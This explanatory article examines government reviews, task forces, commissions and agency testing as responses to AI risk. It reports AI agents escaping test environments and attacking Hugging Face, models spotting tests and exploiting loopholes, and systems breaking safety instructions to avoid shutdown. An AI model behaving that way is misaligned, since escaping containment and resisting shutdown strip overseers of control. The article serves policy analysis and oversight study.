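# Government reviews, committees and agency assessments as a response to uncertain AI risks

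## Kinds of government review and what counts as a safeguard

Governments often order a study of a serious risk they do not yet understand well before they decide on a rule. A commissioned review is any study that a government or legislature orders and that ends in findings or advice, whoever carries it out. It may be the work of a temporary panel of outside experts or of a standing office of civil servants who test AI systems themselves. Most of the disagreement about such reviews is over a separate question, whether AI developers then have to do anything differently.

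In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) worked together to break out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and code. Defense One (2026) reported this from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. By 1 September AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside such environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). On 15 October a White House task force held its first official meeting and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", and that the task force has 120 days for its own work. The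 task force's members discussed no new laws or rules, the White House said, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

### Why the risks are hard to assess

Government reviews are difficult partly because AI changes so quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, said in February that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released in November, reported from internal measurements that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A panel that took its evidence in March and published in October would have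 described agents half as successful as the ones then in use. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the international report, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to update their first edition because a yearly report could not keep up.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is also getting harder as the systems improve. One reason, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that models more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Tests may also err in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and concluded that the benchmarks badly overstate what the systems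 can do in messy real work. Naam does not deny that the systems are improving but disputes how fast, which a government would want to know before setting itself a deadline.

Naam could make little use of data from Anthropic, another leading developer, because that company had not released figures in comparable detail. The firms under review hold much of the evidence, which limits what even a reviewer with unusually good access can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers cannot check the reasoning. OpenAI chose to publish its figures and argues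 that the law should require all labs to track and report such indicators. Until the law does, a government panel without legal powers can review only what companies agree to share.

Reviewers also cannot estimate the risk of the worst outcomes from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Nobody has a count of cases in which people permanently lost control of an AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* in February 2026 that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". Reviewers therefore have to reason from experiments and near misses, which competent people weigh differently. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

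### Who carries out the review

The bodies governments turn to differ in who appoints them, what they can demand, how long they last and how far they can contradict the people who set them up. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual bodies depart from it.

| Kind of review | Who appoints it | Powers | Lifespan | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | A legislature, president or minister | Hears witnesses, gathers evidence, reports | Ends with its report | Formally independent |
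| Expert working group | One government or several | Reviews research; rarely has power to demand documents | One report, or a series | Depends on who picks the writers and controls the text |
| Task force | A president, minister or department head | Coordinates agencies and recommends; officials keep the powers of their own posts | Temporary | Low where members are serving officials |
| Standing advisory council | A head of government or department, often under a statute or order | Advises, on request or on its own initiative | Continuing, with changing members | Outside experts, but the government can choose both members and questions |
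| Parliamentary inquiry | A legislature, from its own members | Questions witnesses; in some legislatures can compel evidence | Length of the inquiry | Separate from ministers, exposed to party politics |
| Agency assessment | A standing government body, on its own mandate | Tests AI systems, by agreement or under law | Continuing | Technical staff inside the executive |

Names are a poor guide to which kind a body belongs to. The clearest attempt at a definition comes from the research arm of the US Congress. In the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a congressional commission is an independent body of several members that meets five conditions:

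1. Congress establishes it.
2. It exists temporarily.
3. It serves in an advisory or commemorative capacity.
4. Members of Congress appoint all or some of its members.
5. It reports to Congress.

Congress has created more than 170 such bodies since 1989, some of them only to organise anniversaries. The definition has no legal force, and the previous edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2025), acknowledges many grey areas. Some bodies that fit the definition are called boards or task forces, while the Greenspan Commission on Social Security falls outside it because the executive branch created it. The White House task force on AI also falls outside the definition. Its members include the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it answers to the president and the White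 House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

A congressional commission can only advise because Congress gives it no power to carry out its proposals. Regulatory commissions, by contrast, usually have authority to administer policy. An advisory commission's recommendations take effect only if Congress or the executive acts on them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that in most cases Congress has no duty even to respond. A democratic reason for keeping this limit is that voters can't remove commissioners as they can legislators.

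A commission's advice has no force by default, but a legislature can change that when it writes the mandate. Five times, Congress told a commission to list military bases to close and committed in advance to a fast-track procedure for the list, which kept individual members from fighting over the base in their own district. In a case that the Congressional Research Service places just outside its definition, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a commission on military names honouring the Confederacy and to implement the commission's plan.

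Standing councils depend more on whoever holds office. The president's science council, which received the White House request, also wrote about AI under the previous president. FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI* describes the council's 2024 report, which President Biden required by executive order and which dealt mainly with how AI could help researchers. The White House set a different question each time. Congress gave another such body, the National AI Advisory Committee, its mandate by statute. Even so, in a draft report to the incoming administration, NAIAC (2025) pointed out that its subjects matched four priorities of the first Trump administration.

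The instructions given to a task force of officials can partly determine its conclusions. The US Justice Department announced a task force in November 2026 to coordinate its enforcement work on AI. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its duties include advising on legislative proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Even if its members work carefully, they are unlikely to recommend a licensing system.

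Agency assessments differ from most other reviews because the agency produces new evidence instead of collecting what already exists. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*. This partly solves the problem of access, but the access depends on the companies' agreement.

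### From a finding to an enforced rule

It takes five steps for a review to produce a change that developers cannot refuse. For example, a panel might find that agents can escape a common type of test environment, and recommend that outside engineers check every such environment before testing begins. The government would then have to accept the recommendation, and the legislature or a regulator would have to turn it into a legally binding rule. Finally, somebody would have to enforce the rule by inspecting the environments and penalising companies that skip the check.

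A review can stop at any of these points. The *International AI Safety Report* deliberately stops at findings and makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably helps it get published at all, since a mix of more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. Many commissions make recommendations that nobody answers. Accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, because a minister can endorse a proposal in an afternoon, while a bill needs parliamentary time and a majority. Follow-through, the share of a review's recommendations that a government puts into effect, is therefore a better measure than the share it accepts. Even once a rule is in place, the regulator may lack the staff or the legal access to find out whether anyone obeys it.

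The steps need not come in this order. A developer may repair a flaw the day a government tester reports it, with no recommendation or rule in between. A government may also act before a review is finished. NDTV reported that at the meeting where the science council's report was commissioned, the White House task force also decided to develop procedures for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. If those procedures change what companies do, they are a safeguard, and they may take effect before the report is complete.

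### Four grades of safeguard

A safeguard is a measure that changes what AI developers do or must do. Findings and recommendations do not count. Safeguards come in four grades, each leaving the developer less choice than the last.

The weakest safeguard is a voluntary commitment. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they added dates. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 (The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Missing either date is not by itself an offence.

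The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes three kinds of safeguard: a duty to disclose, a duty to test or contain, and a public authority's power to stop. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by simulated attack, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that does not comply.

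A higher-grade safeguard is harder to evade on paper, but it is not always more effective. An audit that a company has promised and actually undergoes may protect people better than a testing duty that no inspector checks. Tests that a government laboratory runs by agreement with a developer are hard to grade. The result is a finding, but the developer has already changed its conduct by agreeing to hand over the model before release, which is a voluntary commitment. The value of that commitment depends on what the developer does if the model does badly in the test.

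### What delay means

The delay caused by a review is *T*₁ − *T*₀, where *T*₁ is when a safeguard takes effect with the review and *T*₀ is when it would have taken effect without it. Critics of reviews often count the months between the appointment of a panel and the passage of a law, which is the total time elapsed rather than the delay. The delay is negative if the review brought the safeguard forward, for instance by persuading legislators who would otherwise have blocked it. If the government would never have acted without the review, there is no *T*₀ and the delay is undefined.

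Nobody observes *T*₀. The White House task force's 120 days run to the middle of February 2027. President Trump had already rejected calls for more regulation when the task force met, so the most likely alternative to the science council's report may have been no rule at all, in which case the report delayed nothing. But if some members of Congress hold back a bill until they have read the report, the delay could be several months. The public record would look much the same in either case. Comparing reviewed problems with unreviewed ones helps little, because governments tend to appoint reviews when a question is hard or their own side is split, and such questions move slowly even without a review.

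Whether a safeguard seems to arrive quickly also depends on whether voluntary measures count or only binding ones. A voluntary agreement can be reached within weeks and still delay a legal duty to test, if legislators conclude that the agreement has dealt with the problem.

The debate over AI includes four competing views of commissioned reviews. Some people argue that studying a risk first is rational, because a government that knows more about it is less likely to impose a costly rule that fails. Others suspect that reviews postpone action, and that governments appoint them so that attention fades and the pressure to regulate passes. A third group sees reviews as preparation for law, because they supply the agreed facts and draft provisions that legislators need once they are ready to act. A fourth group argues that a review in which government experts test AI systems is already a safeguard,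 because developers fix the problems the testers find.

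## Why governments appoint reviews

Ministers who order a review usually say they want to understand a problem better, and this is often true. But governments order reviews of only a few of the many problems they understand badly, so scholars have looked for further reasons. In *A Theory of Commission Influence*, Tama (2011) lists the reasons that writers on American commissions have proposed since the 1940s. Policy makers may want ideas, consensus or political cover. They may also want to defuse public pressure, forestall an initiative they dislike, break a deadlock in Congress or get around officials who are obstructing them.

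Six motives cover most of this list. Nobody can observe a motive, and a minister may have several at once. But a government that wants expertise would choose a different timing, membership and mandate for a review than one that wants to escape blame, and those choices are usually public. The table lists the choices one would expect from a government with only one of these motives.

| Motive | Timing | Membership | Mandate |
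|---|---|---|---|
| Getting expertise | Early, before ministers have settled on a policy | Specialists, including some who disagree with the government | Open questions of fact |
| Building consensus | Before a bill, above all when the government lacks a majority | Opposition parties, industry, interest groups | Proposals that all of them could support |
| Sharing responsibility | Shortly before an unpopular decision | Respected outsiders, members of rival parties | Recommendations as well as findings |
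| Gaining time | When pressure is high, with a deadline after the next election or vote | Of little importance | Broad, with no interim report |
| Heading off a rival proposal | Soon after the rival proposal appears | People the appointer trusts | The rival's subject without the rival's remedy |
| Avoiding blame | After a visible failure | Outsiders with formal independence | Narrow, or about other people's conduct |

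In Sweden the first two motives are hard to separate. According to a report the Scottish Parliament published on Scandinavian inquiries, Swedish ministries are small and the constitution shields the better-staffed agencies from political direction, so a cabinet turns to a commission to work out a policy. The cabinet also often lacks a majority and has to bargain with other parties and interest groups before it introduces a bill. In *The Swedish Commissions of Inquiry 1990‒2016*, Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin describe commissions that bring these groups together with academics and have often negotiated compromises.

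A government that appoints a mixed membership does not necessarily want consensus, though. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, matched more than 15,000 members of Norwegian commissions against lists of election candidates from 1972 to 2023, and argue that the commissions are more partisan than scholars had presumed. A party politician might be on a commission to strike a bargain or to look after the government's interests.

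Sharing responsibility and avoiding blame are also easy to confuse, but they differ mostly in timing. A government shares responsibility for a decision it has not yet made and avoids blame for something that has already gone wrong. The American base-closure commissions are an example of shared responsibility.

A government that wants time may need it only until an election has passed, or it may hope that people will lose interest. That hope may be mistaken, since *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) found that press coverage of British crises faded at much the same rate with or without an inquiry. Sulitzeanu-Kenan also reports a suggestion that an inquiry might block a parliamentary committee or a criminal investigation, because of rules about which body has authority over a case and what the press may publish in the meantime.

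### When British governments order an inquiry

Blame avoidance means choosing a course because it reduces the political damage of being held responsible. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) tested whether blame avoidance explains why British governments ordered inquiries into some crises and not others. To allow a comparison, Sulitzeanu-Kenan also identified 620 issues from 1984 to 2003 that had led to no inquiry. Only 6.6% of all the cases led to an inquiry, which implies about 44 cases.

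Sulitzeanu-Kenan compared the events that led to an inquiry with a random sample from the 620. Epidemiologists study rare diseases the same way, comparing patients with a sample of healthy people instead of the whole population. Inquiries are heavily overrepresented in this kind of sample, so Sulitzeanu-Kenan adjusted the statistical model to their true share of 6.6% before estimating how likely an inquiry was.

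The study needed a measure of each possible influence:

- **Blame.** Coders rated how close the blame came to the government. The lowest level, "remote blame", covered private individuals, companies and local authorities. The coders agreed with one another better when Sulitzeanu-Kenan treated the levels as an ordered scale than as unrelated categories, which supports reading them as degrees of closeness.
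- **Media salience.** This was the amount of coverage in national broadsheets, usually two at a time. A more elaborate index, which included the length and placement of articles, added very little information. Broadsheet readers are not typical voters, but over twenty of the inquiry issues the coverage correlated strongly (0.81) with that of the *Daily Mail*, a mass-market paper.
- **Government popularity.** The measure was electoral support for the government. The model also allowed for who was prime minister, whether an election was near and whether the government had already refused an inquiry into the same event.

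Short-term concerns about blame, media attention and government popularity strongly influenced whether governments appointed an inquiry after a crisis. Even a factor that doubled a 6.6% chance of an inquiry would raise it only to about 13%, so governments would still decline in about seven out of eight crises.

Appointing an inquiry has a short-term benefit for a minister, who can answer critics the same day. The report may be damaging, but it arrives much later, perhaps under another minister. Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggested in the 2007 article that opponents may accept less attention now in return for an authoritative and critical report later.

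It's less clear that appointing an inquiry reduces blame. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *If they get it right* (2006), which ran two online experiments with 474 UK citizens, found no evidence that an appointment changes how much responsibility people assign to the politician who made it, or that people give an inquiry's report more weight than other verdicts. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (2021), a study of how governments delegate policy in the European Union, found that governments received a smaller share of public blame when the body they delegated to was independent of them. The two findings are compatible, because people can blame a body for a policy it runs, but a panel that is only investigating a policy hasn't yet done anything they could blame it for. Ministers may also overestimate how much an inquiry protects them, in which case blame avoidance would still explain why they appoint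 one.

### Policy commissions in Denmark and Norway

These British results only partly apply to AI, because Sulitzeanu-Kenan counted bodies that investigate past events and excluded those that advise on future policy. The count would have included an independent inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face, but not the science council's report on AI risks or the White House task force, whose members belong to the executive.

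Hesstvedt and Christiansen (2021), in *The politics of policy inquiry commissions*, studied bodies much closer to most AI reviews. They assembled data on more than 2,000 commissions that Danish and Norwegian governments appointed between 1971 and 2017 to help prepare policy. Earlier researchers had mostly treated commissions as sources of expertise or as places where organised interests bargain. They asked whether party politics mattered as well, and expected the number of commissions to depend on the government's strength in parliament, whether it leaned left or right, and whether it was a coalition. They also expected governments to appoint more commissions on issues that they or the opposition emphasised, which they tested using party manifestos and election surveys.

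In Denmark and Norway, minority governments, coalitions and left-leaning governments all appointed more commissions than their counterparts, with some differences between the two countries. The expectation about emphasised issues held only partly. The number of laws parliament passed in a year had almost no correlation with the number of new commissions in Denmark (−0.05) and only a low to moderate one in Norway (0.25), which suggests that governments don't appoint more commissions just because they are doing more of everything. Some results are fragile, and one estimate lost statistical significance when the researchers left out a single Norwegian government.

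The pattern for minority governments and coalitions best fits consensus-building, since both need the agreement of other parties to pass a law. It would also fit a wish to gain time, since coalition partners who disagree about an issue can hand it to a commission and put off the quarrel. Counting appointments cannot separate the two explanations, but both involve the difficulty of passing a law, and neither depends on a scandal. A government may therefore appoint an AI commission because it lacks votes, even though the British study alone might suggest that it has something to hide.

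### Reasons particular to AI

Governments employ few people who can judge frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In June 2026 an executive order gave the US personnel office 60 days to widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The order gave agencies the same deadline to develop a classified process for assessing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. An administration that is recruiting specialists while it designs the tests has good reason to ask for outside help. Many of the people who could help have worked for AI companies, so it can be hard to tell whether a government picked a panel for its expertise or to please the industry.

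Governments depend on developers for access, so they have a reason to prefer reviews that developers agree to. A company may show a tester what it would withhold from a regulator with the power to punish it. But the review's mandate then probably has to be one the company can accept.

Rivalry with China is another reason to choose a review over a rule. President Trump has said that stricter regulation could weaken the United States in that competition, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. A review lets a president respond to public worry without slowing American developers. The rivalry is also a reason to keep the review short, because if national power depends on AI, the government needs to know soon what the systems can do. Such a review would probably have short deadlines, security officials among its members and a mandate that lists falling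 behind China as a risk.

Divided legislatures may affect AI reviews as Hesstvedt and Christiansen's results suggest. In August 2026, Senate Democrats complained that the administration's governance of AI was unpredictable, as the White House met AI companies to discuss a finished voluntary framework for testing models (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). UA.News reports that lawmakers in both parties have drawn attention to local opposition to data centres. A president who cannot count on a majority for a bill and expects a contentious debate without one can still order a study without Congress.

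### Testing the motives on two American appointments

President Trump announced the White House task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was meant to keep the United States the leader in superintelligence and put the interests of Americans first. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." This puts rivalry with other countries at the centre of the mandate, which fits the choice of an intelligence official to lead the task force.

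The need for expertise explains less about the task force itself. Its four named leaders are all serving officials, and the vice-president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of the four, Scott Kupor, runs the federal personnel office, which would make sense if the administration wanted to hire more specialists. But the task force turned to the science council for scientific advice. The desire for consensus is also a poor explanation, because the announcement promised contact with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies but gave none of them a seat.

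There is better evidence of a wish to prevent stronger regulation. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that on 30 September, four days before the announcement, Clayton rejected a pause on developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could address AI harms. Under its charter, the task force must prevent overregulation while it addresses threats. But Clayton also said that the task force would explore what steps Congress might take, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports. The mandate therefore leaves room for a law, though the chair had expressed doubts about the need for one before the work began.

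The timing would also suit a government that wanted to delay until after an election. AI was an issue in the congressional elections of 3 November, and the task force's report is due months later. This is weak evidence of such a motive, since almost any serious study that began in October would have finished after the elections. Gold describes the 120 days as a short time for such difficult questions, and a president who mainly wanted delay could have asked for a year.

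Blame avoidance is the weakest explanation for the task force. A leader who wanted distance from the result would have chosen outsiders, but Trump wrote that the group "will report to the President of the United States (ME!)". The administration also had less need of a review to shift blame, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told Axios that it is "the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility", in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

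The Commerce Department's testing agreements of May 2026 are a simpler case. Officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before companies released them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements fit that reason well, since they had technical staff examine a factual question before release. Political pressure may also have contributed. Axios calls the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails, and they let officials respond to safety concerns without proposing a law.

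### Why a self-serving motive does not make a review useless

A review appointed for political reasons can still find real problems. The people who order a review are usually not the people who carry it out, and reviewers with a reputation to protect have their own reasons to do the work properly. For example, engineers on a panel that a minister appointed only to get through an election could still discover a flaw in the way companies isolate AI agents.

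Politicians also take a risk when they appoint an independent body. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), a survey of research, points out that public and independent inquiries endanger the people they might implicate. It adds that an inquiry's formal status helps make it legitimate during the investigation, but matters very little once people can read the report and judge it for themselves. A minister can therefore gain some credit for appointing a respected panel and still be harmed by its report.

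Motives can still affect results. *Truth commissions after economic crises* compares commissions in Iceland, Greece and Ireland. It finds that governments that wanted to blame their predecessors set up commissions later, and that the Greek and Irish commissions became openly politicised, while Iceland's helped the country learn institutional lessons. The comparison covers only three countries, and the article also links early commissions to higher trust in institutions before the crisis. That trust could by itself have made it easier to learn from the findings.

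A government's motives for appointing a review do the most harm when it also controls the membership, the questions and whether the findings are published. In the American case, someone who doubts the White House's intentions can check whether the science council's report is published in full, and whether the council was free to recommend the new legal duties that Clayton considered unnecessary.

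## What the reports contain

The president's science council could answer the White House's request with a summary of the evidence on AI risks, a plan of action, recommendations for Congress and the agencies, or technical guidance for engineers. Governments have already received all four kinds of document on AI. Some reports combine them, as California's expert report of 2025 did. Parliamentary committees, such as the one that reported to the House of Commons in November 2026, usually set out evidence before their recommendations. Government institutes that test AI systems also produce results about particular models.

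### Syntheses of evidence

The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, according to the report's Office of the Chair. For the 2026 edition, a team of more than 30 writers summarised research published before December 2025. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to government-nominated advisers, senior academics, civil society groups, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no government could formally veto a sentence.

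Bengio and colleagues were more confident about some risks than others. They cited documented cases of criminals using AI in scams and cyberattacks. They reported that an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such abilities. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hinder these novices. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape everyone's control but were improving in relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

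The report presents findings but does not recommend policies, because its mandate is to supply evidence for other people's decisions. Evidence that a model might help a novice build a weapon does not determine how much economic benefit a country should give up to reduce that risk. If the report had recommended licensing, for instance, governments that oppose licensing would have had reason to reject the findings too. The countries that nominated advisers include China but not the United States.

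The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants and serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

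In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also listed questions it could not answer with confidence, including how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, such as laws, technical standards and codes of ethics, but found little evidence of how well they work.

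In September, the panel published another brief, about the attack on Hugging Face, and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that all three conditions had been present together in a real system. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined.

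The September brief sounds much more alarming than the February finding that AI systems could not yet escape human control. The attack explains part of the difference, but the two groups also define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel uses it when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents could meet the panel's definition for a few days without ever meeting Bengio's, so the brief does not necessarily contradict the February finding.

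The two groups also overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two other scientists, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, have roles in both. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

The UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but its members came close to doing so. They wrote that a balanced approach would combine binding laws with voluntary measures, and called a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who was not under that restriction, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

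### An action plan the government did not adopt

In late 2022 the US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, to study the national-security risks of advanced AI and propose ways to reduce them. Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall of Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people in government, research and AI companies. Their report, *Defense in Depth*, became public in March 2024.

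Gladstone proposed that the executive branch begin with interim measures and tighter controls on advanced chips. Meanwhile, the government would prepare officials for AI emergencies and fund safety research. Congress would then create a regulator and set liability rules, and diplomats would try to write similar safeguards into international law.

The plan included some of the strongest safeguards anyone had proposed to the US government. Gladstone wanted Congress to ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power. The new regulator would choose the limit, which Gladstone suggested could be, for example, just above what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, then its leading model. Developers would need the government's permission to train and release models above a lower threshold. Gladstone also urged the government to consider outlawing publishing the weights of powerful models,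 the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

The State Department did not adopt the plan, which carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told *Time* when the plan was published that the government was very unlikely to impose the training limit without an outside shock. By December 2026 Congress had not created the regulator or banned large training runs, and developers had trained models with far more computing power than GPT-4. The government did tighten export controls on AI chips later in 2024. But it had introduced those controls in October 2022, before Gladstone began its work, so it is hard to know whether the plan made any difference.

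One reason for this outcome is that Gladstone's client, the State Department, could not carry out most of what Gladstone proposed. The department conducts foreign policy and has no power to license American companies' training runs or create a regulator. Even an enthusiastic secretary of state would have had to persuade other departments and then Congress.

### Six recommendations from the House task force

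In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the US House of Representatives appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. That December it published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, on subjects from national security to farming. Its members could introduce bills, unlike Gladstone's clients. One of their guiding principles was to proceed incrementally, because AI was changing too quickly for Congress to expect to settle the subject with one law.

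The table classifies six of the recommendations, in shortened form. Where the task force did not say who a recommendation was addressed to, the table lists whoever would have to act on it. The last column applies the grades of safeguard only to AI developers.

| Recommendation | Addressee | Verb | Deadline | Grade of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission a study of federal and state rules that affect AI across sectors | Congress | Study | None | None |
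| Evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of AI's capabilities | Congress and federal agencies | Study | None | None |
| Identify the responsibilities of developers, producers and distributors for synthetic content | Congress | Study | None | None until Congress acts on the answer |
| Encourage practices that make AI in healthcare safe, transparent and effective | Congress and health agencies | Encourage | None | Voluntary commitment at most |
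| Keep humans involved when AI is used in highly consequential decisions | Organisations that use AI | Encourage | None | None |
| Notify people of AI's role in government functions | Federal agencies | Require | None | None; the duty to disclose falls on agencies |

Three of the six recommendations are for more study. Each would produce another review, so a legislator could follow all three for years before any developer had to change its conduct. Two others encourage good practice, and one would impose a requirement, but only on federal agencies, which Congress can already instruct. None would prohibit anything, and only the healthcare recommendation might lead directly to a commitment by developers.

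None of the six recommendations has a deadline, which makes it difficult to measure whether Congress is following through. The verb "encourage" is also vague, since a single speech or a grant programme could count as carrying out the recommendation.

The six items are examples from different chapters and were not drawn at random, so they cannot show what share of the 89 recommendations would bind anyone. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, a reader could treat the recommendation about human involvement as a call for a legal requirement. A proper count would need two people to classify all 89 independently and compare their answers.

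### Technical guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In a law on AI research, Congress had ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework. The document is for organisations that build or use AI, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

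A company that wanted to sell an AI agent to handle customers' bank payments could use the framework as follows. Under "govern", it would decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes and who can stop its release. Under "map", it would work out who will use the agent and how it might harm them, for instance by sending their money to a fraudster. It would then "measure" those risks, perhaps by having testers try to trick the agent into making payments, and "manage" them by fixing the agent, limiting the sums it can move or cancelling the product.

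NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow the same steps, get the same test results and make opposite decisions about release. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, which covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. Both documents are voluntary, so the framework can act as a safeguard only if a company commits to using it.

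Legislators can give companies a legal reason to follow NIST's optional guidance without rewriting it. Under a 2025 Texas AI law, a company that the state accuses of a violation can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's document on generative AI. Gladstone's licensing plan would have been harder to put into law, because it depended on an agency that did not exist.

### Why the wording is cautious

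People who write reports for governments often have to agree on the text. The UN panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. A group of 40 can usually agree more easily on "may lead to" than on a probability. To try to reduce the pressure to agree, the organisers of the *International AI Safety Report* adopted procedures that call for efforts to reach consensus but allow the writers to record dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*.

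A mandate can also keep a subject out of a report. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so its members did not assess autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological risks. Readers could easily mistake that omission for a sign that these risks are low. The House task force had no such restriction and devoted a chapter to national security.

Officials may also have to clear a text, or may change it later. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. NIST's staff work for the executive branch and could hardly refuse. Scientists who write for the UN's climate and biodiversity bodies instead follow rules for preparing and approving reports that all member states set together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could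 Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN's AI panel has to write its own rules. Before governments created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that its working groups approve and publish their own preliminary drafts, which would have let readers compare a draft with the final text.

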